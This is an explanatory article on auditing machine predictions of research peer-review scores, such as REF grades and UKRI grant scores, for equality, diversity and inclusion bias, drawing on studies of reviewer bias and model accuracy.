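# Auditing Machine Predictions of Peer-Review Scores for Equality, Diversity and Inclusion Bias

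## What the models predict and what an equality audit asks

Machine prediction of peer-review scores is the use of software to estimate the mark that expert reviewers would give a research paper or a grant application. Research funders, conferences and the bodies that assess universities are testing it, mostly because expert review is slow and willing reviewers are scarce. Academics turn down nine in ten of the review requests that UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main UK public research funder, sends out. That figure comes from a personal communication to Sandström and Thelwall (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*

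An equality audit of such a model tests whether its scores, or decisions based on them, differ between groups of researchers in ways that need justifying. The groups are usually defined by protected characteristics, which are attributes such as sex, race, disability and age on which UK equality law forbids discrimination. For each paper or application, the auditor needs both the expert score, which a human reviewer or panel gave, and the predicted score, which the model gave.

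### The marks that experts give

UK universities know expert scoring best through the Research Excellence Framework (REF), a periodic assessment whose results inform how the funding bodies share out block grants (REF 2029, 2025). Panels in 34 subject areas, called Units of Assessment, grade each output for originality, significance and rigour. The grades are 1* for nationally recognised work, 2* for internationally recognised, 3* for internationally excellent and 4* for world-leading (Aberystwyth University, *REF Research Output Quality Criteria*). In the funding calculation in *Can REF output quality scores be assigned by AI?* (Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues, 2022), a 4* article earns four times as much as a 3* article, and anything at 2* or below earns nothing.

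Grant applications go through two rounds. Outside reviewers give each one a whole number from 1 (poor) to 6 (exceptional). UKRI defines a 4 as "very good", with minor weaknesses, and a 2 as "not sufficiently competitive". Applications with low average scores drop out. Members of a funding panel then read the remaining applications, along with the reviewers' scores and comments, and each gives a "prescore" from 0 to 10, to one decimal place. The panel then meets to agree a final score and a ranking. Scales vary between panels, and the Medical Research Council's runs from 1 to 10, according to UKRI's *Peer review panel scoring and definitions*.

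Experts often disagree on scores. Some REF articles were submitted twice to the same Unit of Assessment, through different authors. From these duplicates, Thelwall and colleagues estimated that an article had a roughly 86% chance of receiving the same score both times. The chance fell to about 54% when a different Unit marked the article. Grant reviewers agree much less than that, and their disagreement limits what anyone can expect of a model.

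### The trained predictor

One kind of model, the trained predictor, uses past expert scores to find the features that go with high marks. A team led by Mike Thelwall, an information scientist then at the University of Wolverhampton, built the largest UK example in 2022 for the four UK higher education funding bodies, which commissioned it. The peer-reviewed account is Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues (2023), *Predicting article quality scores with machine learning*.

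The team had provisional REF 2021 scores for 148,977 journal articles. They matched these to Scopus, a bibliographic database, and removed duplicates and articles with very short abstracts. They also excluded articles from 2019 and 2020, which had not yet had time to gather citations, leaving 84,966. Few articles had scored 1*, so the team combined 1* and 2* into one band and kept 3* and 4* as separate bands.

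The team then represented each article as a list of about 1,000 numbers. Some described citations, the journal's citation record, the size of the author team and the authors' track records. Most of the rest recorded words and short phrases in the title, abstract and keywords. Raw citation counts would favour old papers and heavily cited fields, so the team divided ln(1 + citations) by its average for the article's field and year. For example, an article with 20 citations, in a field and year where that average is 2.0, gets 3.04 / 2.0 = 1.52, about 50% above the average. An author's track record was the average of this ratio over their articles from 2014 to 2020.

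In each Unit of Assessment, the software learned from half of the articles which combinations of features went with which band, then predicted the band of the other half. The best of the 32 algorithms were versions of random forests and extreme gradient boosting, two methods that combine many decision trees. In the best Unit, the predictions matched the panel's band for 72% of articles, which Thelwall and colleagues describe as 42% above the baseline. Results were strongest in medicine, the physical sciences and economics. In the arts and humanities, the model did little better than guessing.

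Even in the Units where the models predicted scores best, with 65% to 72% accuracy, using the predictions could change a small university's overall result in a subject by up to 8%. The 2022 report advised the funding bodies against using the predictions to help set scores and recommended a pilot instead.

For an audit, a model's features deserve more attention than its accuracy. Thelwall and colleagues describe the kind of article the system could confidently place in the top band: highly cited, in a leading journal, by a large international team with a good record, and mentioning a robust method such as a randomised controlled trial. The opposite was an uncited article by a lone new author in a rarely cited journal. The software received no data on the authors' sex or ethnicity, but team size, track record and choice of method can all differ between groups of researchers. A group gap that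 arises through topic, method, field or style is an indirect gap. The system seems to have used the words in the abstract mainly as clues to the journal, although REF assessors are told to ignore journal impact factors. In some Units, qualitative methods drew a disproportionate share of low scores, a pattern the software could use. The team found no systematic shift for or against women or early-career researchers overall, but did find shifts within some Units.

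### The prompted language model

The other kind of model, a prompted language model, needs no past scores. It is a general text model of the sort behind chatbots. A funder gives it the assessment criteria and the text of an application and asks for a mark. Its developers trained it on a vast body of writing, but nobody has fitted it to the funder's own decisions.

The best evidence on how this works for current UK grants comes from *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026). The team obtained 2,267 applications from four open calls in 2023, two run by the Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC) and two by the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC). UKRI kept the applications and scores in a secure computing environment with no internet connection, so the team could use only models that run offline. They chose six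 small and medium-sized models whose developers publish the files: four sizes of Google's Gemma 3, DeepSeek R1 32B and Qwen 3 32B.

The procedure is simple enough for an auditor to repeat. The team gave the model a standing instruction to act as an expert reviewer, along with a short or long version of the council's criteria. They then gave it UKRI's six score definitions and the application text, and asked for a written assessment followed by a score from 1 to 6, with fractions if necessary. The team wrote five slightly different wordings of this request. For the Gemma models, they used each wording with both versions of the criteria and averaged the ten resulting scores for each application.

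Scores are averaged across runs because a language model produces its answer partly by chance, so the same application can get a 4 on one run and a 5 on the next. Four 4s and a 5 average to 4.2, which separates that application from one that gets a 4 every time.

UKRI supplied only the "vision" and "approach" sections, which probably lowered the results. The criteria also covered the team, the costs and the ethics, and the human reviewers had that information too.

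### How closely the predicted scores follow the experts

Raw scores from a language model and a reviewer are not directly comparable, even when both run from 1 to 6. The table gives the means and standard deviations (a measure of spread) for the best model, Gemma 3 27B with all ten scores averaged. The last two columns are rank correlations, where 0 means no relation between two orderings and 1 means the same order.

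| Call | Applications | Reviewers' mean (spread) | Model's mean (spread) | Model with single reviewers | Reviewers with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPSRC 1 | 524 | 4.37 (0.82) | 4.70 (0.29) | 0.196 | 0.242 |
| EPSRC 2 | 709 | 4.34 (0.87) | 4.73 (0.31) | 0.198 | 0.301 |
| ESRC 1 | 282 | 4.27 (0.81) | 4.61 (0.35) | 0.170 | 0.192 |
| ESRC 2 | 752 | 4.09 (0.83) | 4.86 (0.25) | 0.179 | 0.232 |

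The model's scores are higher than the reviewers' and less spread out. If both sets of scores in the first EPSRC call followed a bell curve, rejecting everything below 4.0 would remove about a third of the applications using the reviewers' scores and fewer than one in a hundred using the model's. The narrower spread also distorts comparisons between groups. A difference of 0.1 points between men and women is about an eighth of a standard deviation on the reviewers' scale and about a third on the model's, so an auditor who compared the raw gaps would call them equal when the model's is nearly three times as large relative to the spread of scores. This is why Thelwall and colleagues judge the model only by how it ranks the applications, and an audit should start from ranks too.

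The model's rank correlation with the average reviewer score was 0.26 across the four calls. Its rank correlation with individual reviewers was 0.19, somewhat weaker than the 0.24 between one reviewer and another. The 0.26 is not comparable with the 0.24, because an average of several reviewers' scores is a steadier target than a single reviewer's score.

Test theory shows how the three numbers fit together, if we assume that reviewers are interchangeable and that each one's mark is a shared judgement plus independent noise. If two reviewers correlate at 0.24, each correlates with the shared judgement at the square root of that, about 0.49. Since the model correlates at 0.19 with single reviewers, its correlation with the shared judgement should be about 0.38. With three reviewers per application, the expected correlation between the model and the reviewers' average is 0.26, which is what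 the team found. Even a perfect predictor of the shared judgement would reach only about 0.49 with any one reviewer, so a low correlation is partly due to noise in the reviewers' marks.

The model did worse at predicting the panel's scores. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.17 with the average prescore and 0.14 with individual panellists' scores, while panellists' scores had a correlation of 0.38 with each other. Panellists may agree partly because they read the same reviews. They score only the shortlist, where there is less difference to detect because the weakest applications have already been removed.

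Thelwall and colleagues also express the reviewer result as choices between pairs of applications. If a decision maker picks whichever of two random applications the model ranks higher, the choice matches the reviewers' average 57% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

In an older and smaller test with similar results, Sandström and Thelwall ran several language models on 142 applications for Swedish medical fellowships from 1994. The best correlation with the experts' average score was 0.33, a little over half the correlation between reviewers. The model that achieved it was given only titles and summaries, and its correlation was just 0.24 when it was given the full proposals.

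Thelwall worked on all of these studies, so the evidence is less independent than the number of papers suggests. The evidence also covers models that a funder could run on modest equipment. Sandström and Thelwall cite earlier work in which such models did nearly as well as larger ones like ChatGPT at academic evaluation, but a funder that adopts a newer model will have to measure that model's accuracy.

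### What a funder might do with a predicted score

Both research teams suggest using the model to help find the weakest applications for early rejection, so that the rest can get full review. The la Caixa foundation already does a version of this, with human reviewers checking the low scorers. A funder could also use the model to replace one of several reviewers or to break ties near the funding line. The 2022 REF report proposed similar supporting roles, including a final cross-check on scores.

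The risks depend on how the model is used. Early rejection harms applications that the experts would have passed, so the key figure is the false rejection rate, the share of those applications that the model rejects. As a tie-breaker, the model affects few applications, but all of them are near the funding line, where a slight lean towards one group decides who gets the money. A model that stands in for a third reviewer has less influence than it seems if the funder averages its raw marks with the others, because marks that vary little barely change the ranking. I would least trust the model as a bias check, where it gives a second opinion on whether reviewers have been unfair.

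Language models have their own biases, as Thelwall and colleagues acknowledge. If a biased model agreed with a biased panel, the audit would appear to show no bias.

### Where funders stand in late 2026

In September 2026 UKRI announced eight changes to grant assessment, to take effect from October, as part of a plan to cut processing times by at least half by 2031. The changes include limits on demand for popular calls and larger, longer grants for strategic priorities. Programme directors will have more freedom to choose an assessment method, higher-risk awards may involve interviews, and more calls will use distributed peer review, in which applicants review one another's proposals. UKRI staff will test an initial triage in which they can reject applications outright, and UKRI will also trial weighing excellence against the aims of each call.

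The eighth measure, AI-assisted assessment, starts with a retrospective trial. UKRI and the UK Metascience Unit, a government-backed team that studies how research funding works, will compare what AI would have concluded about past applications with the decisions people made. An equality audit needs the same pairing of predicted and expert judgements, and the trial provides it before AI can affect any applicant's funding. UKRI also promises to monitor the equality implications of all eight measures and to keep human judgement central.

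None of this commits UKRI to using AI scores. Ben Steyn, co-head of the Metascience Unit, says the unit builds evidence and leaves policy to others, according to Research Agenda's *The metascience unit sets out its thinking on AI-powered research evaluation* (2026). Steyn also warns against giving a language model a paper without detailed instructions, and wants a set of separately validated indicators instead. UKRI's guidance for its own reviewers, last updated in November 2025, bars them from using generative AI to write reviews, even to correct spelling. UKRI is also funding a toolkit called GRAIT as a follow-up to the 2026 grant study. The Open University's *Three new UKRI projects strengthen KMi’s leadership in AI for Metascience* describes simulations of how AI shortlisting, or a mix of human and AI reviews, would change rankings and workload.

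Organisations have sometimes used AI to screen research before there was enough evidence to support doing so. Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by 'AI triage' to be reassessed* (2026) reported that CRANE, a research network that UKRI supports, used AI triage to reject half the proposals in a funding call and then agreed to redo the review. In September 2026, the European Research Council and the association Science Europe brought together more than 40 research organisations, 20 of which were using or exploring ways to manage demand. Science Europe's *Research evaluation in the era of AI* places AI-assisted screening among the more experimental options. In a survey of almost 400 university staff, three-quarters strongly disagreed with REF panels using AI to assess outputs, according to Times Higher Education's *Most academics strongly opposed to using AI in REF 2029*.

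### Four things a model can do to a gap

A group gap is the difference between two groups in average score, average rank or pass rate. The audit compares the model's gap with the experts' gap on the same items. For example, an audit might cover 200 applications, 100 led by men and 100 by women, of which half pass.

| The model... | Experts pass (men / women) | Model passes (men / women) | Experts' gap | Model's gap |
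|---|---|---|---|---|
| reproduces the gap | 55 / 45 | 55 / 45 | 10 points | 10 points |
| amplifies it | 55 / 45 | 60 / 40 | 10 points | 20 points |
| introduces one | 50 / 50 | 55 / 45 | 0 | 10 points |
| reduces it | 55 / 45 | 52 / 48 | 10 points | 4 points |

With groups this small, chance alone could produce differences of several points, so a real audit has to report a margin of error for each gap. It should also record the direction of each gap, because a model that passed 45 men and 55 women would show a gap the same size as the experts' but in the opposite direction.

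These words describe only how predictions compare with the experts' judgements, not whether those judgements were right. A model that copied its panel perfectly would reproduce any gap in the panel's scores, and if nobody could justify that gap, the model would fail the audit despite being 100% accurate.

High accuracy can also hide a gap between groups that is absent from the experts' decisions. Suppose experts review 1,000 applications, 900 from a majority group and 100 from a minority group, and pass exactly half of each. A model matches 950 of their decisions but wrongly rejects 25 minority applications and wrongly passes 25 majority applications. It is 95% accurate, yet it passes 53% of majority applications and 25% of minority applications. Its false rejection rate is zero for the majority group and 50% for the minority group. These differences have little effect on overall accuracy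 because the minority group is a tenth of the pool.

A lottery passes about half of each group whatever the experts thought, so over many draws it shows no gap between groups, but it is useless for finding good applications. If the experts had a 10-point gap, the lottery would count as reducing it. The models in the 2026 grant study fall somewhere between a lottery and a reviewer, so their noise alone would tend to shrink the experts' gap somewhat. A smaller gap is therefore not enough to show that a model is fairer.

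## Evidence of bias in human peer review

A model trained on experts' past marks can reproduce their biases. If reviewers marked women down or famous universities up, the model's predictions can do the same. Reviewer bias here means giving the same work a different mark because of who wrote it. This is harder to measure than a gap in scores between groups, because a gap can come from differences in the work, and reviewers who undervalue the stronger group's work can give both groups the same scores.

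Observational studies compare groups using scores and decisions that funders and journals already hold, usually after adjusting for field, age or publication record. They can cover hundreds of thousands of manuscripts, but they lack an independent measure of each one's quality. Experiments avoid this problem by changing the author's name on a fixed text or by randomly choosing which reviewers see the name. They tend to be small, and most cover a single conference or journal.

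### What funders' and journals' records show

The modern debate about sex bias in grant review began in 1997, when the Swedish medical researchers Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold analysed fellowship applications from 1994. Sandström and Thelwall later tested language models on the same applications. Reviewers had marked each application from 0 to 4 on the research question, the methodology and the applicant's competence. Wennerås and Wold compared these marks with each applicant's publications, weighted by the standing of the journals. A woman had to be about two and a half times as productive as the average man to get the same mark for competence. Applicants with a tie to a panel member also did better.

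The study covered 114 applicants in one round, and weighted publication counts are only a rough measure of merit. Panels also moderated individual reviewers' marks, so it is hard to tell whose judgement a score reflects. Sandström and Hällsten (2008) repeated the analysis on the same council's 2004 applications and did not replicate the result on sex. Women scored somewhat higher than men with similar records, but applicants with a tie to a reviewer still had an advantage.

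Witteman and colleagues (2019) provide a cleaner comparison, using applications to Canada's main health research funder. In 2014 the funder set up two programmes, one in which reviewers judged mainly the proposed project and one in which they judged mainly the calibre of the lead researcher. After adjustment for age and research area, women's success rate was about one percentage point below men's in the first programme and four points below in the second. Four points is a large gap, since only about 16% of all the applications studied won funding. However, applicants were not randomly assigned to the programmes. Reviewers may have undervalued women's records, or the records may have differed, for example because of career breaks. Using authors' track records to predict scores, as the 2022 REF model did, is closer to judging the person than the project.

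The largest study of journals found no penalty for women. In *Peer review and gender bias*, Squazzoni, Bravo and colleagues (2021) used data from 145 journals on about 1.7 million authors and 740,000 referees to examine how editors chose referees, what the referees recommended and what the editors decided. Papers that women wrote alone or co-wrote did better with referees and editors, with some differences between fields. However, the team did not measure the quality of the papers. If women submitted stronger work, they could have done better than men and still received less credit than they deserved.

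Fox and Paine (2019) analysed more than 23,000 manuscripts in ecology and evolution in *Gender differences in peer review outcomes and manuscript impact at six journals*. Editors sent papers with female and male first authors out for review equally often. Reviewers then gave the papers with female first authors slightly worse scores, and editors were more likely to reject them. The difference varied between journals, and part of it seems to come from the different roles that male and female first authors had on their papers.

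Reviews of this literature have reached opposite conclusions. An older survey, *A multi-disciplinary perspective on emergent and future innovations in peer review*, called the evidence mixed but "overwhelmingly in favor of systemic bias against women" in article publishing. In 2023 Stephen Ceci, Shulamit Kahn and Wendy Williams, who had long disagreed about the question, jointly reviewed the evidence and concluded that tenure-track women and men were at parity in grant funding and journal acceptances. The larger studies of the past decade mostly show small differences, some favoring women and others favoring men.

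The evidence about who does the reviewing is more consistent. *Gender bias in scholarly peer review* (Helmer, Schottdorf and colleagues, 2017) examined 9,000 editors and 43,000 reviewers of the Frontiers journals and found that women were under-represented and that editors of both sexes preferred reviewers of their own sex. A model trained on scores collected this way learns mostly from men's judgements, whether or not those differ from women's.

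The best-known racial gap is in the United States. *Racial inequity in grant funding from the US National Institutes of Health* (Ginther et al., 2011) analysed new applications from 2000 to 2006 for the R01, the standard project grant of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The NIH funded 17.1% of applications from Black lead researchers and 29.3% of those from white ones. A gap of about ten percentage points remained after adjusting for training, employer, publication record, earlier awards and other factors. Applications with strong review scores were equally likely to be funded whatever the applicant's race, so most of the gap must arise in the scoring or before it. Black researchers led only 1.4% of the applications, and unrecorded differences between applicants may contribute to the remaining gap.

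Travis Hoppe and colleagues (2019) found that the funding gap for Black applicants opens at three stages, which *Steps towards equity in research* lists as the decision to discuss an application, the impact score and the choice of topic. Black applicants more often proposed work on community and population health, which wins funding less often. Topic choice accounted for a little over 20% of the gap, so the later *Intersectional inequalities in science* overstates its role in describing the lower funding as "largely explained" by topic.

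One of Hoppe's co-authors went back to the topic result with a different team, because the NIH is really 24 separate competitions. Each of its institutes and centres has its own budget and funds a different share of the applications it receives. In *Associations of topic-specific peer review outcomes and institute and center award rates*, the team found that reviewers scored the topics Black applicants favoured about as well as other topics. Those topics did badly mainly because they went to institutes with low award rates. (A dispute over women's success rates in Dutch grants turned on a similar point about which fields women applied to.)

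A model trained on NIH funding decisions would learn to treat community health as a weak topic, but one trained on the reviewers' scores for the same applications would be much less likely to.

### The EPSRC analysis

In March 2025 the Royal Statistical Society published an analysis of nine years of EPSRC grant data. The Alan Turing Institute worked on the reviewers' comments. According to *Using statistics to better understand researcher funding outcomes*, a UKRI post by the chair of the project's steering committee, the EPSRC was, as far as it knows, the first research council to share data from every step of its funding process with an independent body.

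The odds of success (successes divided by failures) were 32% lower for ethnic minority researchers than for white researchers. For example, if a third of white applicants succeed, their odds are 0.5. Odds 32% lower are 0.34, so about a quarter of ethnic minority applicants succeed. The gap grows with age. The table gives the predicted success rates of lead applicants, from Times Higher Education's *Ethnicity grant-awarding gap widens with age for EPSRC applicants* (2025).

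| Age of lead applicant | White | Ethnic minority | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 36 | 37.4% | 34.2% | 3.2 |
| 36 to 55 | 32.7% | 24.4% | 8.3 |
| Over 55 | 32.1% | 21.3% | 10.8 |

The pattern might reflect fairer treatment of a younger generation, or it might build up over a career. Bhavik Patel, a chemist at the University of Brighton, told Chemistry World that people who fail to win grants get pushed into teaching or administration, which makes the next grant harder to win. The EPSRC has preliminary evidence that earlier success is correlated with later success, but the data cannot show whether this is because successful applicants are better researchers. If Patel is right, a predictor that rewards a strong funding record would repeatedly count an early rejection against the same person.

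*Disparities in Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council awards* (Coe, 2025) reports that women's odds of success were about 13% higher than men's overall and 80% higher for fellowships. For ordinary research grants, which make up most applications, the difference was not significant. At interview, panels with at least one woman ranked female applicants 8.5% higher than male ones, and all-male panels ranked them 7.9% lower. However, the all-male panels nearly all sat before 2016, when the EPSRC introduced its mixed-panel policy, so this comparison can't separate the effect of panel membership from other changes over those years.

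The findings on reviewers' scores are the most relevant to a model that predicts those scores. White and Chinese reviewers appeared to give higher scores to applicants who shared their ethnicity. The effects were modest, and the groups were too small to say much about other combinations. According to UKRI's *Independent analysis provides insights into EPSRC’s portfolio*, the largest effect was that reviewers nominated by the applicant gave higher scores than other reviewers. This effect is not directly related to a protected characteristic, but an applicant with many supportive colleagues can benefit from it more than a newcomer can. An auditor should therefore ask the funder to mark which training scores came from nominated reviewers.

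When the Turing team asked applicants about bias, the applicants' most common suspicion was that reviewers favoured particular institutions. The analysis of outcomes did not support this, although the steering chair called the analysis preliminary. Experiments on journals and conferences, where researchers can hold the submitted work constant, support the suspicion more strongly.

### What changes when reviewers do not know the author

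Reviewers know who wrote a paper in single-blind review but not in double-blind review. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, compared the two at a computing conference on web search and data mining. They randomly split the reviewers into two pools and assigned each of 500 papers to two reviewers from each pool. They used the double-blind reviewers' scores to measure each paper's quality, then tested whether single-blind reviewers were more likely to recommend acceptance than that measure would predict.

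Reviewers who knew who the authors were favoured prestigious ones. A famous author multiplied the odds of a positive mark by 1.63, a top-50 university by 1.58, and Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook by 2.10. In the fitted model, an average paper with none of these advantages has about a 14% chance of a positive mark from such a reviewer. The chance rises to 20% with an author from a top-50 university, 21% with a famous author and 25% with an author from one of the four companies.

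The main objection is that the test measures a paper's quality imprecisely, because it relies on two blind reviewers and blind reviewers of the same paper agreed only weakly (a correlation of 0.38). *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* (2019) shows that the test can then raise false alarms more often than it should. If famous authors really do write better papers, the blind scores will miss some of that difference, and informed reviewers who notice it will seem biased. By a rough calculation from the 0.38 correlation, if famous authors' papers were on average half a standard deviation better, the test would show about half of the reported effect with no bias at all. To explain the whole effect for the four companies, their papers would have to be about one and a half standard deviations better, which seems unlikely.

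Reviewers who could see the names also bid for 22% fewer papers than those who could not, and they favoured papers from top universities and companies. The two pools may therefore have differed in how interested they were in the papers they received.

Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) avoided both problems in *Nobel and novice* by using a single text. Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same institute, had written a finance paper together and kept it off the internet. A journal editor invited about 3,300 researchers to review it. The clean comparison is among the 313 reviewers who accepted an invitation that named no author and then received the paper with Smith's name, Inoua's name or neither.

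| Name on the paper | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith, Nobel laureate | 23% | 19% | 38% | 21% |
| None | 48% | 28% | 22% | 2% |
| Inoua, early-career researcher | 65% | 25% | 8% | 2% |

Reviewers who saw Smith's name were also more likely to agree that the data supported the conclusions, although every reviewer had the same data and conclusions. Inoua, the newcomer, was at less of a disadvantage when the invitation named the author. Researchers who agreed to review a paper by Inoua gave it higher scores than those who had accepted an anonymous invitation, and the disadvantage compared with full anonymity was no longer statistically significant. The experiment used one paper in one field, and a laureate is an extreme case. It shows that a name alone can change scores substantially, but an auditor cannot use it to estimate how much scores would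 differ between, say, a professor at Leeds and a lecturer at Bolton.

Earlier experiments mostly suggest that reviewers favour prestigious authors and institutions, with one exception. In the most famous, Peters and Ceci resubmitted twelve published psychology papers to the journals that had printed them, under invented names and obscure institutions. The journals spotted three and rejected eight of the other nine. There was no comparison group, so the rejections may show only that reviewers are inconsistent. Okike and colleagues sent an orthopaedics journal's reviewers a made-up study attributed to two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons, and reviewers who could see the names judged it significantly more favourably. The exception is Rebecca Blank's trial of 1,498 submissions to the *American Economic Review*, the largest of these experiments. Tomkins and colleagues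 report that authors from the top and bottom institutions in this trial did about equally well whether or not reviewers saw their names. Authors from middle-tier institutions, from abroad or from outside universities did better when reviewers saw their names.

Authors seem to know when their names help them in peer review. IOP Publishing encouraged but did not require authors at its physics journals to anonymise their papers. A study of 156,015 submissions found that prestigious first authors were less likely to do so, according to its abstract on The Living Library.

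Evidence of bias by country is weaker. At the medical journal *Gastroenterology*, American reviewers gave higher scores to papers from American institutions. Tomkins and colleagues looked for the same bias in computing and found a small preference for the reviewer's own country that chance could easily explain.

Hiding names has a less certain effect on women's scores. At the WSDM conference, having a woman among the authors multiplied the odds of a positive mark by 0.78, with a plausible range of 0.55 to 1.11. Tomkins and colleagues found a statistically significant disadvantage only when they pooled this result with those of six other experiments. Comparisons of journals before and after a policy change are no more conclusive. *Behavioral Ecology* published more women first authors after it adopted double-blind review in 2001. The older survey of peer review credits the policy, because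 similar journals had no such rise, but Tomkins and colleagues cite a reanalysis that found a similar rise at journals that had not changed their policy.

Patrick Forscher and colleagues (2019) ran the closest thing to a direct test on grants. They changed the lead researcher's name on 48 real R01 proposals to suggest a white man, a white woman, a Black man or a Black woman, then had 412 scientists review three proposals each. The names made almost no difference to the scores, and the experiment was big enough to rule out all but a very small bias. Ginther's gap still needs explaining, because the experiment tested only the first written reviews, not the panel discussion. Changing a name also doesn't change the topic or scientific content, so the experiment could not detect a gap that arises indirectly through them.

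Schneider, Morgan and colleagues report that in pilot studies, more researchers from under-represented groups won funding when funders hid applicants' names or chose at random among proposals that met the criteria. The UK Metascience Unit is running experiments on anonymous applications, according to UKRI's *Equality, diversity and inclusion* page.

### Groups that few people have studied

Most of this evidence concerns sex, race or prestige, so an auditor will find almost nothing to compare a model with for other groups. The Equality, Diversity and Inclusion Caucus (EDICa), a research project funded by UKRI and the British Academy, searched ten years of literature on funding review. Its *Peer review bias in the funding process* (2024) reports that 44% of the studies concerned sex and 18% race. The search found very little on disabled researchers and nothing on sexual orientation, religion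 or the remaining protected characteristics. The EPSRC analysis reached no firm conclusions about disability because too few applicants had declared one.

Small numbers also limit the evidence on ethnicity. To protect people's identities, the EPSRC report put all ethnic minority researchers into one group for most purposes. Natalie Cozier, who managed a mentoring programme for scientists of Black heritage, complained to Chemistry World that this could hide disparities between them. Studies that guess sex from first names cannot identify non-binary researchers, as *Who Agrees to Review a Manuscript in Ecology and Evolution?* acknowledges.

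Class is not a protected characteristic under UK equality law, and there is hardly any literature on class bias in peer review. *Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites one recent study of conference submissions in which favouritism towards prestigious institutions did most harm to women and first-generation scholars. This suggests that some apparent bias towards institutional prestige may be indirect class bias. The paper's own experiment found that a language model also gave lower scores to papers whose authors had less prestigious affiliations.

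MacIntosh, in *Inclusivity and peer-review*, lists first language, caring duties, type of contract and type of university among the factors that shaped how UK reviewers and applicants experienced review. One interviewee kept a "log book of phrases from successful grants", which helps applicants who have access to one. The University of Manchester has 29 people involved in the panels for the next REF, while 30 UK universities have none. These personal accounts and panel counts don't show that panels mark anyone down, but they give an auditor reasons to examine type of university as well as the legally protected characteristics.

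### How much the scores depend on the reviewer

Even an unbiased reviewer can be a poor guide to quality. The correlation of 0.24 between UKRI reviewers' scores is typical. Sandström and Thelwall cite studies of American and European funders in which reviewers' scores often correlate at 0.2 to 0.4. They argue that much of this disagreement is systematic, because one reviewer cares most about originality and another about feasibility.

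In *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment*, Ward, Jones and Bornmann (2026) analysed 239,521 ratings from H1 Connect, where named experts recommend published biomedical papers as good, very good or exceptional. In their simplest model, differences in how generous the judges were accounted for 26% of the variation in ratings, and differences between papers for 18%. When the model let each judge weigh features such as novelty or technical advance differently, judges accounted for 61% of the variation, and papers and journals together for 7%.

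The 7% probably understates how much papers differ in general. Experts on H1 Connect choose which papers to recommend, so weak ones never appear, and most papers have only one rating. The judges also assigned the labels describing each paper's features. The team reran the analysis on papers with at least two experienced judges and got a similar split, which partly addresses these concerns. They also note that the REF, like H1 Connect, grades work that has already been selected.

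They found little sign of bias in the same data. The authors' sex could shift a rating by at most 0.07 points on the three-point scale, and a shared country added 0.06. They conclude that "The problem is noise, not bias". That may be right for H1 Connect, but the share of variance explained can be a misleading measure of a gap between groups. Suppose the mean scores of two equally sized groups differ by a fifth of a standard deviation. Group membership then explains only 1% of the variation in scores, but if the top 20% pass, about 23% of one group and 17% of the other will pass. The sex differences on H1 Connect were small, explaining under 0.1% of the variation, but an auditor who dismissed every difference that explained less than 1% would miss some serious gaps.

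Noise also changes over time, which matters when a model learns from several years of scores. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, studied first-round reviews at a large machine-learning conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). They estimate that the correlation between two readings of the same paper fell from 0.27 in 2023 to 0.19 in 2027, while the number of papers grew eightfold. Under their model, only 47% of the papers accepted in 2027 would be accepted again by fresh reviewers. Up to 2025, reviewers disagreed about any one paper roughly as much as before, but fewer papers stood out and more scored near the acceptance threshold.

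Reviewers' scores may agree more closely after discussion without being better training data. At ICLR in 2025, the correlation between two reviews of a paper rose from 0.15 to 0.33 during the discussion stage, mostly because reviewers raised low scores on papers that were later accepted. When Arbuzov and colleagues replayed those changes in a simulation that added no new information about the papers, reviewers agreed more but the selection got worse. Real discussions do bring new information, so the simulation shows a risk but does not measure the actual effect. Its result fits with an experiment at NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, which sent 882 papers to two separate committees in 2021. The committees' average scores correlated at 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after it, so discussion within each committee barely increased agreement between them.

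*Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (2026) tested how often two reviewers ranked the same pair of proposals in the same order at ALMA, an international radio observatory in Chile. Reviewers agreed significantly more often than expected by chance under both panel and distributed review. Agreement was lowest between students and the most senior reviewers. UKRI plans to use distributed review more, which could change the mix of career stages among its reviewers and, as a result, the scores.

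### What a model learns from these scores

If a funder assigns harsh and generous reviewers more or less at random, the differences between them cancel out over thousands of training examples, but a consistent bias against one group does not. Suppose reviewers score one group 0.1 points lower, on a scale where scores have a standard deviation of 0.8. No applicant could detect that in a single review. With 2,500 training examples from each group, however, the difference between the two averages has a margin of error of about 0.05, so the penalty is clear enough for a model to learn. The model can learn it without seeing names, since topic, method or track record can indicate which group an applicant belongs to.

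The predictor can then widen the gap created by a small penalty, without adding any bias of its own. Fitted by ordinary regression, it reproduces the average mark of any group that its features identify, but if its predictions correlate with the experts' marks at 0.4, the predictions are spread only 0.4 times as widely as the marks. The same 0.1-point penalty is then larger relative to the spread, as it would be on Gemma's narrow scale. If the top 30% pass, the experts' marks pass about 32% of the favoured group and 28% of the other, while the model's predictions pass about 35% and 25%. The effect is smaller if the features identify the group only loosely, because the model then learns less of the penalty.

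In *AI-assisted peer review*, Checco, Bracciale and Loreti (2021) trained a model on 3,300 conference papers and their review scores, then had it predict the scores of new papers from the text alone. The predictions showed correlations between reviewers' decisions and indirect signs of quality, which the team interpreted as possible bias in the reviewing. A predictor can therefore help a funder see what its reviewers reward, as long as nobody is using it to decide awards at the time.

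Favouritism towards prestige has the best experimental support of the biases in this literature, and a predictor like the 2022 REF model could readily learn it because its citation and track-record features partly measure standing. Nobody has run a name-hiding experiment on REF panels, so the size of any prestige effect in their scores is unknown. The evidence on sex gives no firm reason to expect a gap in either direction, so any gap is better measured in the funder's own scores than assumed from the literature. There may be too few examples from disabled researchers for the model to learn any pattern reliably, or for the auditor to detect one if it has.

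## Choosing the groups and getting the data

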